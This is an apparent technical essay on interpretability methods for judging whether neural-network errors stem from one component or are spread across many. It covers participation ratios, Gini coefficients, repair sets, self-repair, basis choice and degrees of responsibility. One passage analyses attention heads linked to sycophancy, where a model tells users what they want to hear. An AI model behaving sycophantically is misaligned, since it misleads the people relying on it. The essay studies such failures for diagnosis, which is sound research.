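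The steering results show that the direction can be used to change the agent's behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls this a control handle, and asks for further evidence, such as transfer to new settings and effects confined to the behaviour in question, before anyone treats it as an internal cause. The web agent's direction transferred only partly. A more direct test would set each failing run's position along $\hat{v}$ to the typical value in valid runs, leaving everything else unchanged. If that fixed most errors, and the reverse change made valid runs produce selectors like "Search", the direction would be a cause.

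The direction from the end of the prompt predicts errors better than it repairs them, so it is closer to a summary. This gap is common. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between the group averages than the best probe was.

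For example, suppose invented and valid actions differ by 1 unit on average along one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Along a second, independent axis they differ by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two axes separate the groups equally well, but the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Steering along the probe's direction therefore moves the stream mostly along the second axis, although the groups differ mostly along the first.

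Probes can also pick up information that has little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions with a large downstream effect. These steered much better than ordinary probes, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Aghzal and colleagues steered along ordinary probe directions, so a more effective steering direction may exist.

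Other agents are also sensitive to prompt format. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, found a direction that suppresses calls to a code tool in Llama-3.1-8B. A direction taken from prompts with Markdown headings removed 63.9% of the calls when the prompts used a JSON format, but one taken from JSON prompts removed only 15.5% when the prompts used Markdown headings. Some internal signals apply more broadly. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes in middle layers can detect kinds of tool-calling error absent from their training data.

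### Other models and other agent errors

The web-agent study covers one small model, one main prompt design and one kind of error. Related studies also give reasons not to generalise its steering result. In the study by Li and Li, two of seven models failed the comparison with control directions. In Mistral-7B, the chosen directions gained 12 correct decisions, while random ones gained an average of 29.

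Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined tool-use errors in six models in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*. In most of the models, steering reduced unnecessary calls far more than matched random directions did. The error most like an invented selector was calling the right tool with wrong arguments. Their probes detected this error with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90, but steering in either direction had no effect on it. As in the search for hallucination neurons, randomly chosen neurons detected errors almost as well as selected ones.

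Repairs also need to be checked against the action the task required. In Phi-3.5-mini, Li and Li corrected 107 wrong decisions, but they turned another 46 into different wrong decisions and broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions that their method changed or could have changed. The net gain of 55 correct decisions does not show either problem, and counting how many web actions are on the list would not show the first.

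Larger commercial models also struggle to turn plans into page actions. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) found that this was the main bottleneck for three of them, though that doesn't show that the same internal process is at work. In one of the paper's set-ups, the model gives the number of a listed action instead of writing a selector, so it can't invent one. But it still has to find another way forward when the page lacks the search box its plan relies on.

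## How to measure how distributed a failure is

The web agent's invented buttons look distributed if we count attention and MLP blocks, but compact if we count directions. Comparing failures requires several numerical measures, because each one leaves out something that another includes.

### Counting contributors

Suppose an analyst has an attribution $a_i$ for each of $n$ components, such as the amount by which it lowers the margin. The participation ratio is

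$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The participation ratio works like a count, so ten components with equal shares have a ratio of 10. If one component has a share of 0.91 and nine have 0.01 each, the squared shares add up to 0.829 and the ratio is 1/0.829, or about 1.2. Researchers also apply the formula to variances to estimate how many dimensions a set of activations occupies. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) lists such ratios separately for each model, text position and normalisation. Listing them this way would also be useful for attributions.

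The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequal the shares are. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,|a_{(i)}|}{n \sum_i |a_i|}$$

The score is 0 when all $n$ components contribute equally and $(n-1)/n$ when only one contributes. The maximum for ten components is therefore 0.9, and the example with one dominant component scores 0.81.

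Idle components raise the Gini coefficient but don't change the participation ratio. If ten components contribute equally, adding 90 that contribute nothing leaves the participation ratio at 10 but raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.9. Gini coefficients are therefore hard to compare between networks divided into different numbers of components. The participation ratio is insensitive to a long tail of small contributions. If one component supplies half of an effect and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the ratio is 4, although it takes 801 components to account for 90% of the effect.

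### Repairs and their side effects

Attributions don't show what it would take to correct the failures. Let $R(S)$ be the share of failures that an analyst corrects by changing the set of components $S$ in some stated way, and $H(S)$ the share of correct outputs that the same change spoils. The smallest repair set for a target share $q$ has size

$$k_q = \min\{|S| : R(S) \ge q\}$$

If the original error rate is $e$, the new one is $e(1-R) + (1-e)H$, so the change helps only when $H < R\,e/(1-e)$. For the web agent, $e$ is 32.6%, so $H$ must stay below about half of $R$. In one of their repairs, Aghzal and colleagues changed three MLP blocks and the ten attention heads with the highest causal attribution. This fixed 4.4% of invented actions and broke 3.5% of valid ones. At those rates, the share of invented actions would rise from 32.6% to 33.5%.

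Measuring harm also helps avoid mistaking general damage for a distributed failure. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray classifier that may rely on annotations printed on the images. Zeroing one suspect head changed 5% of predictions, and zeroing three changed 10%. The paper concludes that many heads encode the annotations redundantly. But predictions changed at least as often on normal images as on annotated ones, so the three heads may matter for classification in general.

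Finding the smallest repair set is rarely practical, since 144 attention heads already have 481 million groups of five. The sizes of published repair sets are therefore upper limits on the minimum. These sets can also overfit the sample used to find them. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), 24 of 476 components in a small language model recovered 91% of the effect of a cue on the model's answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random sets did. Another set of 24 seemed to account for the cue's effect on the model's explanation of its answer, at 2.42 times the random baseline, but this result did not replicate on separate data.

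### Joint effects and single effects

Let $E(S)$ be the change in the margin when an analyst intervenes on all the components in $S$ at once. The interaction gap is

$$\Gamma(S) = E(S) - \sum_{i \in S} E(\{i\})$$

Single ablations can miss an effect when two components are full backups for each other. Either component can supply the whole effect alone, so ablating one gives zero, even though ablating both removes the whole effect. The table compares three ways ten components could lower a margin from +0.5 to −0.5, with attributions taken from single ablations.

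| Pattern | Participation ratio | Gini | Smallest repair set | Interaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share of 0.91, nine of 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten equal shares | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Two full backups, eight idle | Undefined (0/0) | Undefined (0/0) | 2 | 1 |

The gap is negative when an effect needs several components at once, like the steps of a procedure. Removing either of two necessary steps eliminates the whole effect, so the effects of removing each one separately add up to twice the effect of removing both. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes such overlap among heads that help a model continue repeated text. In four models, the effect of removing the five most obvious heads plus the effect of removing the rest of their group was well over the effect of removing the whole group.

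The sign of the gap also depends on which run the measurement starts from. Components A and B cause an error only when both are in their unusual states. Their gap is 3 points of lost margin when starting from the healthy run and −3 points of recovered margin when starting from the failing run.

Gaps are easiest to interpret when effects are measured as changes in the margin, because counting changed answers can create a gap where none exists. For example, when ten components contribute equally to the margin, removing one might not change the answer while removing all ten does, even though their effects on the margin add up exactly. This affects how to read *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies cases where an image conflicts with what a model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those, removing any single head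 was not enough. Single removals still moved the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads' separate effects adding up could explain much of the result without any heads acting as backups.

KL divergence, another common measure, quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. For small shifts, it grows with the square of the shift. If two components each cause the same small shift, their combined divergence is therefore four times that of one alone, or twice the sum of their separate effects, even if the components don't interact.

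*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses this measure for heads involved in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For one pair, removing both heads had an effect of 0.004, while the effects of removing each alone added up to 0.019. The paper interprets this as redundancy between backup heads. But at least one of the heads must have a single effect of 0.0095 or more, so removing both disturbed the output less than removing that one alone. If the heads were backups for each other, removing both should disturb the output more. The two removals seem instead to have partly cancelled each other out.

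### Cancelling signs and duplicate signals

The participation ratio and the Gini coefficient use absolute values, so they count contributions that cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much this matters by splitting the logit of each predicted token into contributions from single MLP neurons and attention channels (single numbers inside a head's output). The number of components behind one prediction ranges from 3,000 to 200,000 across models when contributions are measured by absolute size, but is only in the dozens when they are measured against the net total. The contributions against the predicted token typically add up to about seven times the net total.

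In Oskin's main model, 53 components account for 90% of the net, but that count also depends on convention. The opposing contributions are 20 times the net, so the supporting ones must be 21 times the net, and the 53 components make up only about 4% of the support. Calling them the whole explanation assumes that the other contributions cancel without affecting the model's choice.

A direct test partly supports the small count. When Oskin kept eight components at the position of the prediction and set all the others there to zero, the model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components instead never preserved the token in 115 predictions. However, the model could still use everything it had computed at earlier positions, so the eight components did not produce the token alone.

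Duplicate signals also inflate the count. In a small model from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, attention layers 2 and 3 both wrote to the same coordinate of the residual stream. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 for setting it to zero, so layer 3 was mostly amplifying an existing signal. An analyst who ranks components separately would count that signal twice. But the researchers warn that merging components this way can hide superposition if one contribution isn't close to a multiple of the other.

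### Self-repair after an ablation

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's output adds to the top token's logit, with the total effect of replacing that output with one from another prompt.

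For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers also use the output. Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the logit, and late MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the drop in the logit, so a layer that adds 1 to the logit would appear to add only 0.3 when measured by removing it.

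Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found that the amount varied greatly from token to token, and that removing a head sometimes even improved the prediction.

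Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation step. If removing a head changes the normalisation factor from $S$ to $S'$, then with all the other components held fixed

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head added 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair.

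The latest work suggests that the other components don't switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models to judge whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that supply just over half of the verdict. They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

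$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Components with a negative $\gamma_r$ are counterweights. They oppose the signal in ordinary runs too, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. These proportions may not hold elsewhere because the researchers chose components that write words related to truth or falsity. Measurements at intermediate strengths, which the researchers left out of the fit, also lay close to the lines.

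If a head pushes the output towards a wrong token by 3 logits and a counterweight cancels 60% of whatever the head writes, ablating the head raises the margin by 1.2 logits. An analyst who reports only this total effect, and not the head's direct effect of 3 logits, could mistake a strong contributor for one of many weak ones.

### Replacement values and averages

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a component outputs 5 on inputs the network gets right and 6 on failures. Setting it to zero on a failure removes all 6 units, but replacing it with its average on correct inputs removes only the 1 unit that distinguishes failures. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing an output with zero, an average, or the output from another prompt corresponds to different values of $\lambda$, and that the value for a zero or average replacement changes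 from prompt to prompt. Results from different kinds of ablation are therefore not directly comparable.

Normalisation adds to the problem because it can offset an ablation. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, the normalisation factor changed in the offsetting direction on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, 99% when they replaced it with the average, and 100% when they replaced it with zero.

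Averaging over failures can also make concentrated causes look distributed. If a different component causes each of ten failures, the ten components have equal average attributions and the participation ratio is 10. Repairing 90% of the failures means repairing nine components. Yet each failure has a ratio of 1, so an analyst should compute the ratio for each failure before averaging.

### One failure in different units

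All these measures start from a list of components, so dividing the network differently can change the result. For example, if a later layer reads the activation vector (1, 5) along the direction (1, 0), the two coordinates contribute 1 and 0, and the participation ratio is 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the contributions to 3 and −2. These partly cancel, so the reading is still 1, but the participation ratio rises to 1.9.

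Some of the cancellation Oskin measured could come from this, because channels inside an attention head have no privileged basis, although MLP neurons do.

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) measured how the choice of basis affects how unevenly patching effects are distributed in GPT-2 Small. They divided the residual stream into groups of dimensions and patched in one group at a time from a run that differed in one piece of information, such as the previous token. They computed the Gini coefficient of the groups' effects.

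| Axes | Average Gini over five tests |
|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Learned rotation | 0.71 |

The first two results agree, as one would expect in a space with no privileged basis. The learned rotation places each activation close to its nearest neighbour within every group. Its training didn't use the patching results, so it wasn't guaranteed to produce concentrated effects. The Gini coefficient also depends on how the effects are scaled. In the first test, it was 0.33 for raw effects in the original coordinates but 0.05 after dividing each effect by the number of dimensions in its group.

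The choice of how to divide a network into larger parts raises the same problem. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) split the image classifier ResNet18 into an encoder, which turns a photograph into 512 numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a class. They wanted to know which part was at fault in each error. They used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, as a reference and kept only the errors on photographs that CLIP classified correctly.

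For each error, they translated the encoder's output into CLIP's representation and used CLIP to classify it. If CLIP's classification was now wrong, they attributed the error to the encoder, and if it was still right, to the head. By this test, 61 of the classifier's errors came from the encoder and 84 from the head.

They checked the method by randomising the weights of a few neurons. Damage throughout the encoder produced 4,271 encoder errors and 405 head errors, while damage to the head produced 101 encoder errors and 4,571 head errors. They then damaged only Residual Block 3, a group of layers late in the encoder, and sorted the resulting errors twice, dividing the network differently each time.

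| Part that contains Residual Block 3 | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (original division) | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Head (alternative division) | 438 | 3,809 |

Moving the boundary shifted the balance towards the head by 745 of 4,247 errors, which is the right direction because the damaged block was now part of the head. But the method attributed most errors to the head under both divisions, including 72% under the original division, when the head was undamaged.

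A likely reason is that the damaged encoder's output still contained enough information for CLIP to recover the class, although the classifier's own head could no longer do so. If so, "head error" means that a different head could have succeeded, not that the original head is faulty. An engineer might correct such an error by either restoring the block or retraining the head on the block's altered output, so a successful repair wouldn't show which part was at fault.

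Analysts can limit this freedom by choosing the units before they look at the failures and reporting results in more than one set of units. If a failure is distributed whether it is measured in neurons, heads or learned features, that is much stronger evidence than a high participation ratio in one of them.

### Is the spread in the task or in the training?

The same task can have a concentrated mechanism in one model and a distributed one in another. In the study of conflicts between images and learned knowledge, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group effect in PaliGemma 3B, while the effect was spread over 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B. However, the two models differ in size, design and training data.

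*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports a more controlled comparison, between sparse and ordinary models with the same pre-training loss. OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code, and the sparsest kept about one weight in 1,000. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, so the task doesn't determine how widely a mechanism is spread. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability.

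The researchers used one simplified circuit, with only 7 nodes and 4 connections, to predict an error in the full model. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. In a long list, the brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls. As predicted, the full model wrongly closes long nested lists with a single bracket.

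These counts are meaningful only if the search finds the circuit the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third, and then tried to make the search fail. One test used a meaningless task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although nobody had trained the model to do it. The genuine task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

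Drori also ran the search 100 times on sentences about two people of different genders, in which the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person mentioned. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Those circuits used a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

Normalisation partly explains why the circuits were small. Removing most of the network shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step enlarges whatever remains, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. The same effect may partly explain why Oskin's eight components looked sufficient. Setting unused nodes to zero instead of their average also usually made circuits smaller, but Drori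 now suspects that using the averages would have given more faithful circuits.

Drori's criticism applies to the search and not to sparse training. It leaves open whether the sixteenfold difference would survive a stricter search.

### The earlier cases on these measures

Few of the earlier studies measured enough to fill in a row of the table below. The participation ratios and interaction gaps come from the worked examples, where the readings are exact sums before any ReLU. The rows for trained models list changes that researchers tested, and smaller changes may exist. A dash means there are no suitable data.

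| Case and units | Participation ratio | Smallest change reported | Failures repaired | Correct outputs harmed | Interaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked photograph, input values (worked example) | 150,528 | About 51,600 inputs | The one studied | — | 0 |
| Misread feature in 20 dimensions, active features (worked example) | 5 | 1 feature | The one studied | — | 0 |
| Misread feature in 1,000 dimensions, active features (worked example) | 250 | 5 features | The one studied | — | 0 |
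| Attack on 100 overlapping features, inputs (worked example) | About 22 | — | — | — | 0 |
| Harmful connections in a one-layer model, virtual weights | — | — | — | — | — |
| Errors predicted from overlapping concepts | — | — | — | — | — |
| Rounding differences, single additions | — | — | — | — | — |
| Failed additions and subtractions, neurons | — | Up to about 50 per layer | Over 97% | — | — |
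| Wrong minus signs in Llama's determinants, layers | — | 2 layers | 35% flipped | 97% of right minus signs | — |
| Invented reference titles, neurons | — | 224 neurons | Net gain of 6.5 points | Included in net gain | — |
| Invented buttons, heads and MLP blocks | — | All heads in one layer and 3 MLP blocks | 8.9% | 2.4% | — |
| Invented buttons, directions | — | 1 direction | 85.4% | 7.0% | — |

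## When blaming a component is wrong, and what to say instead

How widely an error is spread across components doesn't show whether any of them is to blame. Ten layers could contribute equally to an error and all be defective, while one layer could produce an entire error by doing exactly what it does when the network answers correctly. Blaming a component requires further tests, and if they show that no component is to blame, an engineer still needs another explanation to work from.

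### Four tests for a culprit

Published searches for culprits suggest four tests:

1. **Repair.** Changing the component corrects the failures, and does so better than an equally large change to randomly chosen components.
2. **Harm.** The same change spoils fewer correct outputs than it repairs wrong ones.
3. **Contrast.** The component behaves differently when the network fails and when it succeeds.
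4. **Repeatability.** A fresh search on new data picks the same component.

| Suspect | Repair | Harm | Contrast | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Pass | Pass | Pass, against the original file | Pass |
| One input value of an attacked photograph | Fail | Pass | Pass, barely | Fail, all are equal |
| Two late layers in Llama's determinants | Partial | Fail | Fail | Not tested |
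| Hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B | Unclear | Fail | Pass | Partial |
| Neurons for invented titles in Qwen2.5-32B | Small gain | Pass, on a small sample | Pass | Pass, by design |
| Heads and MLP blocks in the web agent | Mostly fail | Pass, for the best group | Not tested | Not tested |
| One direction in the web agent | Pass, without a random comparison | Pass | Pass | Not tested |

A component can fail one test and still be at fault. The shop scale that adds 5 grams to everything fails the contrast test but is still faulty. A component that passes only the contrast test is a symptom of the failure, but it can still help detect it, as the hallucination neurons may turn out to do.

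A claim that a component causes failures deserves at least as much checking as a claim that a feature represents a particular thing, which researchers already test in similar ways. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a team at Anthropic checked a supposed Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in images, and its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present. When the team set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge.

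Beckmann and Queloz also discuss when a feature's activation counts as a mistake. On one philosophical view, a feature's function is what training selected it to do, so activating for anything else is an error. This view identifies where an error appears, but not what caused it. If "Christmas" sets off the feature for "December", the December feature misfires, but the cause is its overlap with the Christmas feature.

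### Eleven votes to none

Responsibility can also come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on this cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. If one voter switched, the candidate would still win 10 to 1. But if five others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6 to 5, and this voter could have reversed it. So $k$ is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In an actual 6 to 5 vote, every voter on the winning side could have reversed the result alone, so $k$ is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1.

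The same calculation works for errors in which many contributions add up:

| Error (worked examples) | Smallest repair | Responsibility of each contributor | Contributors with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked photograph | About 51,600 inputs | 1/51,600 | 150,528 |
| 1,000 components that each lower the margin by 0.003 | 334 components | 1/334 | 1,000 |
| Misread feature in 1,000 dimensions | 5 features | 1/5 | 135 |
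| Misread feature in 20 dimensions | 1 feature | 1 | 4 |
| Two components, harmful only together | 1 component | 1 | 2 |

A very low responsibility score is a good reason not to blame a component, but a high score is a much weaker reason to blame one, because the scores don't have to add up to 1. In the close election, each of the six voters has a score of 1, for a total of 6. If two tokens are nearly tied, every contribution larger than the gap between them also has a score of 1, and there may be thousands of these contributions. The score then reflects how close the decision was rather than anything about a particular component.

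The score also depends on which changes count as possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls a block of eight votes and another controls a smaller block. If the first voter can split the block four against four, the second voter's choice becomes decisive, so the second voter has a responsibility of 1/2. The same is true if the second voter has one vote and the first has 1,000. If blocks can't be split, the larger block always wins and the second voter has no responsibility. Likewise, an analyst who only switches components fully on or off may reach a different verdict from one who also tries running them at half strength.

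Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knows. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A neuron has no knowledge, so only responsibility applies to it.

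As the marksmen example also shows, an analyst could mistake uncertainty about which component caused an error for responsibility shared among components. Suppose a search narrows an error down to ten attention heads, exactly one of which causes it. Each head's expected responsibility is 1/10 only because the analyst doesn't know which one is the cause. Further experiments would identify that head, whereas in a distributed failure they would leave the shares unchanged.

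### Systems that come apart and systems that don't

Anyone looking for a component to blame assumes that the system divides into parts with separate jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits William Bechtel and Robert Richardson with a model of scientific discovery in which a scientist first splits a system's behaviour into tasks (decomposition) and then looks for the part that performs each one (localisation). Localisation fails if the tasks don't match the parts, or if what a part does depends so heavily on the others that studying it alone is uninformative.

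These methods work best on what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. In a building with well-insulated rooms, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out between rooms. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperature throughout the building.

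In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver call near decomposability the assumption behind reverse engineering. They retell Simon's parable of two watchmakers who keep getting interrupted. One builds stable sub-assemblies and loses little work each time, while the other has to start the whole watch again. Simon concluded that evolved systems are likely to be modular. But Povich and Craver point out that some mechanisms, such as regular networks of simple nodes, have no modular level between the whole and its smallest parts.

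The parable gives little reason to expect modules in a neural network. Training adjusts all the weights together to lower the average loss, so there is no half-built assembly to fall apart.

Superposition can also make a network look more decomposable than it is. Each overlap between features may seem weak enough to ignore, but when many features are active, the overlaps can add up and cause a misreading. To treat the features as separate, an analyst has to show that the total overlap among features active at once is small.

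Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for a system's property to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties. An attack on a linear classifier with equally sized weights meets all four if the parts are the inputs' contributions to the score:

- **Rearrangement.** Swapping parts changes nothing. The contributions are all the same size, so their order doesn't matter.
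- **Size.** Adding or removing parts changes the amount but not the kind of property. More inputs give a larger shift.
- **Regrouping.** Adding the contributions up patch by patch gives the same total.
- **Linearity.** The parts neither help nor hinder one another.

A few statistics, such as the number of inputs and the average size of the weights, can explain a failure that is an aggregate. To explain other failures, we have to describe how the parts are arranged. For example, when Stevinson and colleagues placed three classes in a plane, moving one class direction helped the attacker without changing the average overlap. If two components cause an error only in combination, they violate the linearity condition.

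Wimsatt warns that approximations make systems look more aggregative than they are. The total gain of a chain of ideal amplifiers doesn't depend on their order. Real amplifiers are linear only over a limited range, so their order matters outside that range. The linear account of adversarial examples is likewise most reliable for very small changes to the input.

A property that fails these conditions can still be explained. An electronic oscillator contains a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor, none of which oscillates alone, and engineers can calculate its frequency from the parts and their connections. An error without a responsible component can be just as explicable, though the explanation may be harder to work out. Wimsatt, following the biologist Richard Levins, distinguishes engineered circuits from evolved systems, whose subsystems developed together and may not be clearly separable.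 Trained networks are more like evolved systems in this respect.

### When a failed search is informative

Analysts often report that a failure is distributed because they couldn't find a responsible component. That is weak evidence unless the search could have found one. Several checks would make it stronger:

- Plant a known fault and see whether the search finds it. Jiang and colleagues did this with programming bugs. Hu and colleagues' method blamed an undamaged part for most of the errors from a planted fault, so its report that a block is healthy would mean little.
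- Change components in groups as well as singly, analyse each failure separately, and repeat the search in other units.
- Find another explanation that predicts which inputs fail.

The attacked linear classifier meets this standard easily, because anyone can calculate every contribution exactly. The evidence on wrong signs and on the web agent is narrower, because the researchers tested only some of the places where a fault could be.

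### Explanations that don't name a component

An explanation without a culprit should still predict something and suggest something to do. Six forms are available:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What an engineer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaps between features | Which features disturb each other | Add dimensions, reduce the overlaps or improve the decoder |
| A margin too small for the accumulated noise | Errors concentrated in close decisions | Widen the margin, reduce the noise or recheck close decisions |
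| A class of inputs | Errors wherever a stated condition holds | Test those inputs, add training examples or send them to another system |
| A direction in the activations | More errors further along the direction | Monitor it or steer against it |
| A training pressure or a capacity limit | An error rate, often for many designs | Change the data, the scoring or the size of the model |
| A probability derived from the network's structure | How often an unseen failure will occur | Decide whether the risk is acceptable |

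An explanation based on overlaps is incomplete unless it also describes the decoder, the computation that reads the features back. Shi and colleagues give the example of two sparse features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU reads both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. More generally, a linear decoder that must handle every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of active features, whereas a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. The same overlaps can therefore be harmless or harmful depending on the decoder, and retraining the decoder may be easier than moving the features.

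Comparing the margin with the noise helps an engineer choose between remedies. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 on average, and many small disturbances together add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The network is then wrong 2.3% of the time. Halving the noise or doubling the margin cuts this to about 0.003%, and an engineer can do either without knowing which disturbances caused a particular error.

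An explanation in terms of inputs can be precise even if it doesn't explain what happens inside the network. A tester who reads "The model closes long nested lists with one bracket too few" knows exactly what to try. Explanations based on training are usually the least specific about individual cases. The statistical account of hallucination, for example, predicts roughly how many birthdays a model will get wrong, but not which ones.

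Rare failures are hard for all of these approaches because there may be no examples to study. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has explored the idea that a good account of a rare failure may be an estimate of its probability. The estimate would be derived from the network's structure instead of from a count of failures in testing.

The chance of a misreading is simple to estimate when features have random directions. With eight active features in 1,000 dimensions, typical interference is 0.089, and a misreading requires 5.6 times that, or 0.5. Under a normal distribution with a small correction, the chance that a given absent feature is misread is about 1 in 100 million, so a million random tests would almost certainly find no such error.

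The estimate assumes that the overlaps are independent. Suppose the analyst notices that the eight features are related in meaning to the absent one and overlap with it by an average of +0.03. Their average total is 0.24, so random variation has to supply only the remaining 0.26, and the estimated chance of the failure rises to about 1 in 550. The correlation explains the failure here, because accounting for it makes the estimate nearly 200,000 times higher. Such an estimate is much harder to make for a trained transformer, because it would have to follow these correlations through many nonlinear layers.

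### Were the units wrong?

The main objection is that an analyst who finds no responsible component has just used the wrong units of analysis. An error spread over thousands of neurons may come from a single feature that nobody has identified yet. Failures do sometimes become compact when described in new units, as with the web agent's invented buttons or a classifier whose boundary tilts along one direction.

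In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that neurons were good units all along and disputes that superposition caused the polysemantic neurons in well-known early examples. One neuron in an image model had seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed shapes, which also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

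Cammarata also audited the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the two poles of each neuron (presumably its positive and negative activations) separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that about 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. The blogger thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the result of an earlier OpenAI project, which interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

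Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, an error may not come from any single component. Most of the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied followed readable rules, yet the model's mistakes seemed to come from many weak responses. Nanda raises a related worry about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but contribute to something dangerous when active together with a neuron for socks.

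Readable neurons wouldn't remove interference from the residual stream either, because a language model usually has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions.

Toy networks provide the best reply to the objection that better units would reveal a responsible component. Their designers generated the data, so they know every feature and already have the right units, yet the networks still make errors when features overlap. No further search will find a component responsible for those errors. Likewise, no choice of units can recover a birthday that never appeared in the training text.

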